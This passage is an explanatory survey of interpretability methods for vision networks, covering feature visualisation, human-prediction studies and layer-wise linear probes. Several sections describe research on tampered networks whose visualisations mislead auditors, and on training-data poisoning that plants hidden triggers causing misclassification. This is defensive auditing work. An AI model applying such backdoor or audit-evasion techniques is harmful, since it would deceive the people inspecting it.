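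People who expect curves can easily see them everywhere, so Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations. He labelled each image "curve", "imperfect curve", "unrelated" or "opposing curve". He took a fixed number of images from each band of activation strength, because a random sample would have contained almost no strong activations. His labels matched the activations well, and when the neuron fired strongly, the image nearly always contained a curve.

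Sampling the bands equally makes strong activations look more common than they are. At their true frequencies they almost vanish, and most of the images labelled as curves fall where the neuron fires weakly or not at all. As a compromise, the researchers weighted each level of activation $a$ by its size as well as its frequency $p(a)$, which estimates how much it contributes to the neuron's average output. The share of a label $c$ is then

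$$\text{share}(c) = \frac{\sum_a a\,p(a)\,p(c \mid a)}{\sum_a a\,p(a)}$$

where $p(c \mid a)$ is the fraction of images at that level with the label. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves make up 55% of the neuron's output.

Cammarata and colleagues attribute the other 45% to labelling errors and noisy images. They have some evidence for this, since many supposedly unrelated images turned out to contain faint curves when they worked out which neurons in the previous layer had driven the response. But this second check wasn't blind, and hours of staring at curves had given Cammarata afterimages that made faint ones hard to judge. I would trust the 55% figure more than this explanation of the rest.

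### Computing an image from the network

A photograph with a dog's eyes in it nearly always contains the rest of the dog's face, so ranking photographs rarely separates the two. Feature visualisation gets around this by building an image from scratch. Its objective is

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x} f(x)$$

where $x$ is an image and $f(x)$ is the unit's activation. For a channel, $f$ is usually the average over all positions. The standard search is gradient ascent:

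1. Start with random noise.
2. Run the image through the network and record $f(x)$.
3. Compute the gradient $\nabla f(x)$, which gives the effect on $f$ of a small change to each pixel value.
4. Change the image to $x + \eta \nabla f(x)$, where $\eta$ sets the step size.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 hundreds or thousands of times.

The network's weights stay fixed throughout, and only the picture changes.

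The search in this plain form mostly produces something like coloured static, which still activates the unit strongly. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, link these patterns to adversarial examples, images with small, deliberate changes that make a classifier fail. Part of the cause seems to be that layers which skip positions or pool neighbouring values leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient, though Olah and colleagues don't claim to understand the effect fully.

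Blurring the image at every step reduces noise but also removes real edges. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert instead have the search adjust the waves that add up to the image. Coarse waves form its broad shapes, and fine ones form its edges and texture. They write the image as $x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(w \odot z)$, where $z$ describes the waves, $w$ boosts the coarse ones and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$, the inverse Fourier transform, adds them up into a picture. Each adjustment to $z$ changes many pixels together. The best possible image is the same as before, but the search takes a different path and tends to end at a less noisy image.

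Before each of the 2,560 steps, they also randomly shift the image by up to 16 pixels, rescale it by up to 5%, rotate it by up to 5 degrees and shift it again by up to 8 pixels. Static rarely survives these changes because it depends on exact pixel positions, but a picture of an ear does.

A single optimised image can suggest the wrong label. For one channel in the mixed4a layer, the search produced what looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. When the researchers computed several images at once and added a term that rewarded differences between them, some had no eyes, which suggested that the channel responded to fur texture. Photographs supported this interpretation, including one of a spoon with a colour and texture similar to dog fur. However, rewarding differences can also introduce details that have nothing to do with the unit.

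This recipe breaks down in deeper networks. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, found that the images it produces for a vision transformer have far more energy in the fine waves than photographs do. Their method, MACO, describes each wave by its magnitude $r$, or strength, and its phase $\varphi$, which determines where its crests fall. It fixes $r$ at the average over ImageNet and searches only over the phases:

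$$\varphi^{*} = \arg\max_{\varphi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[f\left(\tau\left(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})\right)\right)\right]$$

Here $\tau$ is a random crop with added noise, and $\mathbb{E}_\tau$ is the average over such changes. The choice makes sense because people recognise objects mainly from phase.

The resulting images look more natural, but they don't produce the highest activation. For one transformer, the average class score was 5.12 with the full method and 11.7 when Fel and colleagues left out the crops and noise. They also acknowledge that a network may rely on patterns that natural images don't have, which a fixed natural spectrum could hide. Other researchers search only among the outputs of a generative model. These images are the most realistic, but it is unclear which details come from the network and which from the generator.

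### When the image and the unit come apart

All these remedies favour pictures that people can read, so a readable picture doesn't prove that the unit responds to the same thing in photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) built networks in which the picture produced for a unit is unrelated to how that unit responds to photographs.

"Don't Trust Your Eyes" shows that a unit's visualisation can differ from what the unit detects in photographs. The paper adds a small classifier to InceptionV1 that distinguishes photographs from images optimised to visualise a unit, which is easy because the optimised images begin as noise. A new unit copies the output of a feather detector when the input is a photograph and that of a doughnut detector when it isn't. The new unit therefore detects feathers in photographs, but its visualisation shows a doughnut. With a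 small change, the visualisation can show any picture, including the Mona Lisa. Altering the visualisations of the whole last layer reduced ImageNet accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

A second method needs no classifier, because optimised images usually activate units much more strongly than any photograph does. The researchers gave a ResNet-50 extra filters that stay inactive until activations exceed the range photographs produce. All 512 units in one layer then had nearly identical visualisations, and accuracy didn't change.

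These networks had been deliberately tampered with, so the researchers also examined an ordinary InceptionV1. They used its class units because their correct labels are known, and compared the activations of optimised images and photographs at every layer. They scaled similarity so that photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. Optimised images scored close to 0 against photographs of their own class through the first two thirds of the network, where a cat photograph was about as similar to the optimised cat image as to a photograph of a pizza. Similarity rose only in the last third.

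A researcher who records which early units fire on a visualisation, and assumes the same units drive the feature on photographs, could therefore reconstruct the wrong path for photographs. However, the experiment covers only one visualisation method and only class units. A curve detector has few layers below it, so its visualisations may be processed more like photographs.

Geirhos and colleagues also prove a limit on what any such method can guarantee. Suppose someone knows the images that give a unit its highest and lowest activations, together with both values, and wants to predict its response to other images. Guessing the midpoint is never wrong by more than half the range. The theorem considers any rule $D$ for turning this information, $\Phi$, into predictions. For every unit $f$, there is another unit $f'$ with the same extreme images and values for which

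$$\lVert f' - D(\Phi(f')) \rVert_\infty \ge \frac{f'_{\max} - f'_{\min}}{2}$$

The left side is the largest error over all images, so no rule beats the midpoint guess in the worst case. The result holds for neural networks in general, for trained ones, and even for functions that only increase. A function that rises from 0 to 1 may stay near 0 until the end or jump almost to 1 at the start, and its two endpoints are the same in either case. A straight line in one dimension is an exception because two points determine it.

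The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show that visualisations usually mislead, or that units like $f'$ are common in networks trained in practice. It also assumes that the extremes are the only evidence, so it doesn't apply to someone who has also examined photographs that activate the unit moderately. Knowing that a unit's response changes slowly enough from one image to the next would also help, because one could then tell whether its response to a new image is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to explore a network, not to confirm a hypothesis, which seems right.

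The photographs that most strongly activate a feature can mislead if someone has tampered with the network. In *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2024) altered networks so that both these photographs and the optimised images changed while performance stayed about the same. Circuits they found by pruning the network withstood this manipulation, but a second manipulation that targeted the circuits changed them too. The risk is greatest for an auditor examining a network that someone else trained.

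### How much the images help people

One way to judge an explanation is by whether it helps people predict what the network will do. Barez and colleagues call this "explanation utility" and define it as people's accuracy with the explanation minus their accuracy without it.

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues gave people reference images for a channel in InceptionV1 and asked which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. Participants were right 82% of the time with optimised images and 92% with photographs, compared with 50% by chance. With a single reference image, the figures were 65% and 73%. Experts did no better than lay people.

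The task favours photographs, though, because the new images came from the same kind of source as the reference photographs. Participants could match backgrounds or whole objects without knowing what drove the channel. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a test in which such matching would help less. They showed participants two copies of one photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and asked which copy would activate the unit more.

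Accuracy was about 67% with optimised images, about the same with photographs, and 60% with no reference images, so the explanation utility was only about 7 percentage points. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered would have scored 63%. Optimised images no longer did worse than photographs, but they also did no better on the kind of causal question they are meant to help people answer.

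*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) applied the earlier task, without the squares, to 767 units from nine models. Photographs helped more than optimised images in every model, with accuracy around 80%, and newer models were no easier to interpret than InceptionV1. For two of the models, the researchers then used slightly less extreme test images, at the 99th percentile of activations. Accuracy fell sharply, and with optimised images it came close to chance.

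People who had studied only the extremes therefore knew little about how the unit behaved just below them, which is a strong reason to sample the whole range. However, part of the drop may reflect a harder question, since the two test images were also closer together in activation.

In a study with 174 participants, Fel and colleagues used a similar covering task on class units. Participants made better predictions with MACO's images than with the older method's, which gave no significant benefit over having no images. The vision transformer was the hardest of the three networks to predict.

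Human studies are hard to scale. Testing every unit in InceptionV1 would take over 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. Automated scoring is cheaper, but *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) describes shortcuts in public evaluation data that can inflate the scores. Those data are text, so it is unclear how large the problem is for vision.

### Finding features that someone planted

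Even if photographs help people at least as much, synthesised images may still be useful, because a collection of photographs can't reveal a response to something it doesn't contain. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether synthesised images could reveal such responses, using features they had planted so that they knew the correct labels.

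Researchers altered the training data of a ResNet-50 so that 12 triggers would make it misclassify images. Four were patches pasted into the image, such as a smiley face, four were visual styles, such as wood grain, and four were ordinary objects, such as forks. The researchers relabelled some training photographs containing forks as "cicada", and the network then gave that label to about 31% of test photographs with forks.

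For each of nine methods, 100 people looked at the synthesised images and tried to pick the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. People averaged no more than 50% correct with any single method. Visualisations that used the Fourier recipe were among the worst, and images for inner neurons linked to the wrong answer helped less than images for the class unit. People did best when shown the images from all nine methods, but not by a significant margin. None of the methods reliably revealed the styles.

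Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) report in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* that one entry in a follow-up competition beat the previous best of 49%, and that two of the five entries identified all four secret triggers, which were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Both of those methods compared the network with a clean copy, which a researcher studying an ordinary network doesn't have. The styles remained hard to identify, so failing to find an unexpected response is weak evidence that there isn't one. Planted triggers also tend to be strongly learned, and natural quirks may be harder to find.

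### Changing one property at a time

A researcher can test whether a property of a picture drives a unit by drawing pictures that differ only in that property. The method comes from visual neuroscience, and *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* applied similar methods to single units in an image classifier.

Curves suit this approach because a few numbers describe them. Like Gorton after them, Cammarata and colleagues varied the orientation $\theta$ and radius $\rho$ of drawn curves $s(\theta, \rho)$. In standard deviations, the response is

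$$T(\theta, \rho) = \frac{f(s(\theta, \rho)) - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the unit's activation on the dataset. A plot of the response against one property is a tuning curve, and a plot against two is a heat map.

For neuron 379, the best drawings gave responses up to 24 standard deviations above the mean. It responded to a wide range of radii but only a limited range of orientations. Colour and brightness made little difference. Across the ten neurons, each neuron's response formed a bell-shaped curve around its preferred orientation, and as one neuron's response faded, another's rose. Other neurons, which respond to two orientations, help fill the gaps that Gorton later studied. *Curve Circuits* (2021) used the same kind of measurement to compare these neurons with hand-built ones.

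The neuron also responded weakly to straight edges, so it might respond to any shape at the right orientation. To check, the researchers drew angles and gradually rounded them into arcs. The strongest response rose with each step towards a curve. A straight edge can be treated as a curve with an infinite radius, so a weak response to it fits the label.

Drawings also have limits. Some barely visible changes in orientation or radius shifted the response by several standard deviations, so a tuning curve describes the general pattern better than it predicts the response to any particular picture. A bare arc on a plain background also differs from a photograph, so a huge response to it shows that the shape can drive the neuron, but not that it usually does.

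The researcher also has to choose the right properties to vary. One neuron in the next layer, mixed4a, seemed to detect upward-facing curves but also responded to curves at two other orientations. Photographs that activated it showed the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle, so it is better described as a detector for tilted circles in three dimensions. Varying only orientation and radius would not have revealed this.

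A boat can't be described by two numbers the way a drawn curve can, so the nearest equivalent for complex features is an edited photograph. Klotz and colleagues, for example, altered pictures of birds one attribute at a time.

### Which evidence supports which claim

Cammarata and colleagues distinguish four of the claims contained in "this neuron detects curves." *Causality* means that the neuron responds to curves themselves, not to something that accompanies them. *Generality* means that it responds to many kinds of curve, and *purity* means that it has no other meaningful function. *Family* means that the curve-detecting neurons together cover all orientations.

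To show that a property causes a feature to respond, Cammarata and colleagues rely mainly on feature visualisation and on tracing responses back to the previous layer. Given the work of Geirhos and colleagues, feature visualisation looks more like a source of hypotheses than proof of causation. Drawn or edited images provide better support, especially when adding the property raises the activation and covering it in a real photograph lowers it. The photographs are needed because a network may process drawings differently from photographs.

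Showing that a feature responds generally requires drawings or edited images that vary the properties expected not to matter, and photographs that show the variety found in the world. Testing a family of neurons requires measuring the same tuning curve for every member, because one neuron's curve can't show a gap in the others' coverage.

Purity, meaning that a feature responds to only one thing, is the hardest property to establish. Photographs from the feature's whole range of activations are the best evidence, but they can only reveal responses to things in the collection. Several varied visualisations can reveal responses to other things, though the planted triggers show how much they can miss.

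Researchers can start tracing a unit's inputs before they know whether it responds only to the concept in its label, as long as they don't yet assume that those inputs help detect that concept.

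## Finding the layer where a feature becomes readable

Once researchers know what a feature responds to, the next step is to find out how early in the network that information is available. They usually train a linear probe, a simple model that predicts the feature's response from the activations of one layer, and plot how well it does at each depth. If a probe on layer 2 already predicts the response of a boat detector at layer 9, the network needs little computation to produce that response, and the detector's sources probably lie near the pixels. If no probe before layer 8 predicts it, the last few layers are a better place to look.

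### Fitting a probe at every layer

The method goes back to Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. It has four steps:

1. Freeze the trained network, so that the measurements can't change it.
2. Run labelled images through it and store the activations at every layer.
3. For each layer separately, train a linear classifier to predict the label from the stored activations.
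4. Test each classifier on new images and plot its accuracy against depth.

At layer $k$, with activations $h_k$, the probe computes

$$p_k = \mathrm{softmax}(W_k h_k + b_k)$$

where softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and $W_k$ and $b_k$ are the only numbers that training adjusts. Training a probe of this kind can't get stuck in a poor local solution, so a bad score at one layer is unlikely to be an accident of the fitting.

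Alain and Bengio fitted probes to a 50-layer residual network and had them predict the ImageNet class. The error fell with almost every block:

| Place in the network | Channels | Probe error |
|---|---|---|
| Input pixels | 3 | 0.99 |
| Block 1 | 256 | 0.94 |
| Block 4 | 512 | 0.87 |
| Block 8 | 1,024 | 0.77 |
| Block 13 | 1,024 | 0.51 |
| Block 16 | 2,048 | 0.31 |

They first pooled each channel over the whole grid, because early layers hold too many numbers for a practical probe. The probe on the input therefore had only three numbers, one per colour, while the probe on the last block had 2,048. The extra numbers probably explain some of the improvement, but they can't explain all of it, because the number of channels stays the same from block 8 to block 13 and the error still falls by a third.

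It may seem odd that later layers do better, since no layer can add information about the photograph. If $X$ is the label, $Y$ an earlier layer and $Z$ a later layer computed only from $Y$, then

$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. What improves with depth is the form of the information. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion and a printout of hexadecimal digits that contains even more information. Only the photograph would warn a person in time. A property is *readable* at a layer if a linear probe can predict it from the activations there, and a property can be present long before it is readable.

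Some of this change of form happens without training. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the random layers of an untrained network lowered the probe's error from 8% to 2%, so probing studies need an untrained network for comparison.

Probes can also reveal layers that do nothing. Alain and Bengio built a deliberately bad 128-layer network with a skip connection around the first half. The network learned to classify digits, so its final accuracy alone would have hidden the problem, but probes showed that no useful signal passed through the bypassed half.

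### Peaks, plateaus and the place of the probe

A probe's score rises steadily through the layers when it predicts the same classes as the network. For other properties, it often rises and then falls. In *From Edges to Depth*, Sanghavi (2026) probed a vision transformer for object boundaries, which it had not been trained to report. The probe predicted whether each patch contained an outline drawn by human annotators. Average precision, which has a maximum of 1, rose from 0.456 before the first layer to 0.817 at layer 3 and 0.833 at layer 5, then fell to 0.617 at layer 12, barely better than in an untrained network.

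Most of the rise in this curve happens by layer 3, but the peak comes at layer 5, so there is no single layer at which boundaries "appear". A report that names one layer should include the whole curve, or at least the threshold used to choose that layer.

Small differences between peaks also call for caution. Sanghavi also probed for each patch's distance from the camera and places the peak at layer 8, two or three layers after the peak for boundaries. Sanghavi treats this gap as evidence that the network computes local structure before the layout of the scene. But the average error was 0.0875, or about 88 centimetres, at both layer 5 and layer 8, so these figures hardly support that order, though it may be right.

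*DINOv3* (2025) shows a clearer contrast in a vision model with 7 billion parameters. Classification improved smoothly over the layers, while distance estimation, tracking and the matching of points on 3D objects peaked around layer 32 and then declined slightly.

Layer numbers from different models aren't directly comparable. *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) compares language models that take in raw image patches with others that receive images already processed by a separate vision network. In Gemma 4 12B, which has no separate vision network, a probe identified the concept in an image 8.4% of the time at layer 0 and 95.5% at layer 21. In Qwen3-VL, which has one, accuracy was already 94.2% at layer 0, because its vision network had done most of the visual processing before layer 0.

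The position of a probe within a layer also matters. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, fitted nearly 90,000 probes to 15 vision models on 18 datasets, at eight points inside each transformer layer. The best point was just after the activation function in the MLP block for 64.8% of the 270 combinations of model and dataset. The residual stream leaving the layer, where most people attach their probes, was best for only 5.9%.

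The vector inside the MLP block is generally wider than the residual stream, so its advantage may come partly from giving the probe more numbers. Odonnat and colleagues also chose the best point by test accuracy, so their reported gains are upper limits. Still, two studies may disagree about the layer where a feature becomes readable only because they attached their probes at different points.

### Probes that memorise

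A probe learns its task from examples, and it may learn more than the researcher intended. Suppose a probe predicts "has wheels" from activations in a late layer, where the network has nearly determined the image's class. The probe could succeed by memorising which classes have wheels, such as buses, bicycles and prams, even if nothing in the layer represents wheels.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this kind of memorising in ELMo, an early language model. Their real task was to label each word as a noun, a verb or one of 43 other types. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same in all sentences, so "dog" might always be type 17. A probe can do well on the control only by identifying the word and memorising its label. The difference is the probe's selectivity:

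$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the larger one could learn almost any labelling of the words, so we learn much less about ELMo from its success. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only a tenth of a point.

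The choice of measure can also change which layer looks best. With the linear probe, ELMo's first layer had higher accuracy than its second (97.2% vs. 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 vs. 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that a word's identity is easier to read from the first layer, which would help a probe memorise.

Each word needs to keep the same random control label every time it appears, though Barez and colleagues describe the labels only as random. If each occurrence got a new random label, no probe could beat chance on new sentences, and the control would not measure memorising.

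For the wheel probe, an equivalent control would assign each class a random "yes" or "no" and use that label for every photograph in the class. Suppose the probe scores 94% at layer 9, where the control scores 89%, and 90% at layer 5, where the control scores 64%. Selectivity is then 5 percentage points at layer 9 and 26 at layer 5, so layer 5 offers better evidence of a wheel feature despite the lower accuracy. Testing the probe on vehicles from classes it never saw in training would be a more direct check.

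*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind selectivity that accuracy on random labels must come from the probe alone. It tested a method that prompts the language model instead of training a separate classifier. The method scored 74.48% on a control task with random labels, less than 20 points below its score on the real task. This gave it the worst selectivity in the comparison, although another test had suggested the opposite. A representation that makes words easy to tell apart also makes the control task easier, so low selectivity is a reason for further tests but doesn't prove that the property is absent.

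### A score for how late a feature becomes readable

Probes like these need labels. Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024) avoided this requirement in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* by having probes predict the strength of dictionary features.

The researchers trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 90 epochs, or passes through the training images, reaching 78.9% accuracy. They then used non-negative matrix factorisation to learn a dictionary of 10,000 directions from the penultimate layer, the one just before the class scores. The dictionary had ten directions per class, and about five times as many directions as the layer had neurons. Its training set had about 58 million activation vectors, one for each of the 49 grid positions in every image. When the researchers replaced the layer's activations with reconstructions from the dictionary, more than 99% of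 the network's predictions stayed the same.

To measure how readable each feature was at earlier layers, they used $\mathcal{V}$-information, which comes from *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020). Ordinary mutual information assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, for whom an encrypted message reveals as much as the original. $\mathcal{V}$-information counts only what an observer can extract with a permitted set of predictors, $\mathcal{V}$:

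$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(x \to z) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(z) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(z \mid x)$$

Here $z$ is the feature's strength and $x$ is the data available to the predictor, such as the activations at one layer. $H_{\mathcal{V}}(z)$ is the lowest average loss when predicting $z$ without $x$, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(z \mid x)$ is the lowest average loss with it. The loss is the negative logarithm of the predicted probability density at the true value of $z$.

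Fel and colleagues permit only linear predictors with bell-shaped errors of a fixed width. With the width they chose, the cost equals the squared error plus a constant. The best guess without the data is the average of $z$, which costs $\mathrm{Var}(z)$, the variance. The best linear prediction leaves a fraction $1 - R^2$ of that cost, where $R^2$ is the share of the variance that the prediction explains. The difference is

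$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(x \to z) = \mathrm{Var}(z) - (1 - R^2)\,\mathrm{Var}(z) = \mathrm{Var}(z)\,R^2$$

For a feature with a variance of 1, $\mathcal{V}$-information is therefore just the $R^2$ of a linear probe.

$\mathcal{V}$-information can differ greatly from ordinary information. Suppose a feature is on when exactly one of two neurons, $a$ and $b$, is on, and all four combinations are equally common. The two neurons determine the feature completely, but no weighted sum of them predicts it better than a constant, so its $\mathcal{V}$-information is zero. A later layer can compute $a + b - 2\max(0, a + b - 1)$, which equals 1 when exactly one neuron is on and 0 otherwise. The feature is then perfectly readable, although the network has gained no information.

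The complexity score $K$ averages $\mathcal{V}$-information over $n$ layers and subtracts the result from 1:

$$K(z, x) = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\ell=1}^{n} I_{\mathcal{V}}(f_\ell(x) \to z)$$

where $f_\ell(x)$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ for image $x$. A high $K$ means that the feature becomes readable only late. (One sentence in the paper has this the wrong way round, but the formula, the appendix and the results all agree.) In theory the score has no fixed limits, but in practice it fell between 0 and 1. Four invented features in a four-layer network show how it behaves:

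| Feature | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Average | $K$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue sky | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Whiskers | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Fur | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| Wheel | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.625 | 0.375 |

Blue sky is almost fully readable from the start, whereas whiskers become readable mainly at the last layer. Fur and wheel have the same $K$, but fur is half readable from the first layer and fully readable only at the last, while wheel is unreadable at first and fully readable by layer 3. The score is useful for ranking thousands of features, but someone tracing a single feature needs its whole curve.

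### From blue skies to insect legs

Fel and colleagues sorted 10,000 features, too many to inspect by hand, into 150 clusters and examined 30 that covered the range of complexity. The simple clusters included grass, sky, sea, lines, blurred backgrounds and watermarks. The middle ones included trademarks, signs of low image resolution and human features, although ImageNet has no class for people. The complex ones included ears, curves, whiskers and insect legs. Complex features also varied more when the researchers added noise to the photographs. The ranking agreed well with a different measure of complexity, based on redundancy among features, from *Going Beyond Neural Network Feature Similarity* (Chen, Zhou and Yan, 2023).

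Curves are surprising to find among the complex features, since InceptionV1 has curve detectors in its early layers. The two findings may be compatible, because the labels come from looking at clusters of features in the penultimate layer of a different network. A feature there that looks like "curves" may respond only to a particular curve in a particular setting.

The catalogue also leaves out anything that the network computes halfway and then discards, as Sanghavi's transformer seems to do with boundaries, because all of its features come from the end of the network. It may favour easy features too. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to report one easy and one hard property of its input, and got both right on all the test data. In the layer before the output, the easy property explained over 50% of the variance and the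 hard one about 5%. Describing the easy property therefore reduces reconstruction error more, so a dictionary that minimises this error could miss hard features that the network computes reliably.

Fel and colleagues next asked how simple features reach the penultimate layer. They compared the final strengths of the 100 simplest and the 100 most complex features with the activations on the two paths through each residual block (the skip connection and the block's own convolutions). They measured similarity with centred kernel alignment, which is high when images that are similar in one set of activations are also similar in the other.

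For simple features, the skip connections carried nearly all the information after about the third block. For complex features, the similarity grew gradually on both paths, as if each block added a little. The researchers repeated the analysis with $\mathcal{V}$-information, another ResNet-50 and another dictionary, and found the same overall trend. Skip connections copy activations by design, so they most likely carry a simple feature such as "blue" forward. But a similarity score doesn't follow a signal through the network, so the early and late versions of "blue" might match only because both depend on the same blue photographs.

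### How complexity changes during training

Fel and colleagues used a similar score to measure when the network learned each feature. They took the features of the finished network, measured how readable each one was in the penultimate layer after every epoch, and averaged the results. Features that become readable in later layers also tended to become readable later in training. The correlation was about 0.5, so a linear fit on complexity would explain only about a quarter of the variation in learning time.

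They also measured how much each feature matters to the output. The network computes class scores from the penultimate layer with a single linear step, so a class score $y$ is approximately a sum of contributions $w_i z_i$, where $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $w_i$ its weight for the class. The importance of a feature is the average size of its contribution:

$$\Gamma(z_i) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,|w_i z_i|\,\right]$$

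Important features were usually simple by the end of training, but not especially so after the first epoch. This may be partly because simple features such as grass appear in more photographs than complex ones such as insect legs, and a common feature gets a higher average importance than a rare one with the same weight. Complex features still matter as a group. When the researchers removed them progressively, starting with the most complex, the network's accuracy fell noticeably.

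Fel and colleagues found that the average complexity of all features rose quickly at the start of training and then levelled off, while the complexity of the top 1% of features by importance fell as training went on. They compare this to sedimentation, with important features settling into earlier layers.

The fall in complexity may not mean that individual features moved to earlier layers. A new dictionary was extracted at every epoch, so the top 1% of features at epoch 20 may not be the same features as the top 1% at epoch 90. Complexity would also fall if simple features replaced complex ones among the most important.

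The other reason is an assumption behind $K$ that every layer holds each feature in the form easiest for a linear probe to read. If a layer holds a feature in another form, as in the two-neuron example, $K$ overstates the feature's complexity. The researchers consider the assumption reasonable for a trained network, because training pushes the network to make the classes linearly separable, but they acknowledge that it clearly fails early in training. Some of the apparent settling may therefore be a change in the form the network gives a feature rather than in where it computes the feature.

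*Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (Järve, Khajuria and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to following individual features. The researchers trained a separate sparse autoencoder on the class token at each layer and training checkpoint. To find a feature at another layer or checkpoint, they applied the feature's original autoencoder to the activations there and also looked for the best match in the autoencoder trained there. They kept whichever result gave the higher rank correlation across images. The layer where a feature was most detectable moved mainly early in training, and more often towards the input than away from it.

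The direction agrees with sedimentation, though Fel and colleagues saw important features become simpler after the initial rise in complexity. The method also matches features by correlation, so if hulls and sails nearly always appear together, it could match a hull feature at one layer to a sail feature at another and record a move that never happened.

### The same progression in vision transformers

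The ResNet-50 results may be partly due to convolution's small windows. A vision transformer has no such limit, so it could in principle detect objects in much earlier layers. Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025), in *From Colors to Classes*, examined four transformers with the same 12-layer design but different training, and found much the same progression from simple to complex features.

The researchers labelled neurons instead of fitting probes, using an automated method called CLIP-Dissect. It ran 113,305 images through each network and used CLIP to find which of 20,000 common English words best matched the images that most activated each neuron. The researchers kept labels that scored above their layer's average, which left labels for a little over 300 of the 768 neurons, and sorted the words into categories.

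Colours were the largest category in the first layer and had almost vanished by the last. In the first layer of the transformer trained on labelled images, for example, 19 neurons had the label "green". Textures and materials were prominent in the early and middle layers, and objects, animals and plants in the late ones. The number of different concepts also grew, from fewer than 100 in an early layer to about twice as many in a late one. A ResNet-50 showed a similar overall trend, with more texture neurons in the middle.

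Such labels are rough. Each neuron gets one word, which describes polysemantic neurons poorly, and in an earlier user study people judged that only about 55–80% of CLIP-Dissect's descriptions fit. But the main trend appeared in all four transformers, and a separate model that estimates visual complexity generally scored images higher when they activated neurons in later layers.

The disappearance of colour neurons seems to conflict with the colour features that Fel and colleagues found at the end of their ResNet-50, probably because the two studies measured different things. Dorszewski and colleagues labelled the output neurons of the MLP blocks, which contain what each layer *adds* to the residual stream. If the stream already carries "green" from an early layer, a late layer doesn't have to add it again. Even if no single neuron represented green, a probe might still be able to read the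 colour from a direction spread over many neurons.

### Readable information that has no effect

A probe's success doesn't show that the network uses the information. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) compared what probes could decode with what the network used, in a vision transformer they had trained to count black shapes on a grid. They fitted probes for the count, and copied activations from one image into another to see whether the network's answer changed.

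In one pair of images, the first had two shapes and the second was identical but missing one of them. By the middle layers, a probe could read the count from the class token with over 90% accuracy. But copying the class token from the first image into the second changed the network's answer from 1 to 2 only when done in the final layers.

The patches that contained shapes showed the reverse. In the middle layers, probes read the total count from them poorly, but when Huang and Chang copied the patch of the shape that both images contained, the answer changed to the count of the image the patch came from. In the final layers, probes read the count from these patches with over 90% accuracy, but copying them had no effect.

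A researcher who relied on probes would therefore have picked the wrong tokens at both depths. The evidence comes from a single network, an artificial task and 20 pairs of images, so it doesn't show how common such mismatches are. The class token result also doesn't rule out that the network uses that token's middle-layer count as one source among several, because later layers may overwrite the copied count with information from the other patches.

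Removing the direction that a probe reads does not by itself show that the network uses that direction. When Sanghavi did this for distance, the probe's error rose by 49% to 165%, depending on the layer. This shows, as expected, that the probe depends on the direction. As Sanghavi acknowledges, showing that the network uses distance to classify images would require measuring the effect on its class scores.

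### Readable before or after the network computes it

The layer where a feature first becomes readable can also be earlier than the layer where the network computes it. In the boat example, the boat detector is at layer 9, the hull detector is at layer 5, and the detectors for sails and water are at layer 6. A linear probe for "boat" at layer 6 can combine the hull, sail and water features itself by adding them with positive weights. It may well reach high accuracy, even though the network doesn't combine them into a boat feature until layer 9.

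In a vision transformer, probing can also place a feature's origin too late. Suppose the model computes a wheel feature in the patch tokens around a wheel at layer 4, and attention copies it to the class token at layer 7. A probe on the class token will first find the feature at layer 7. Probing the patch tokens as well would reveal it at layer 4.

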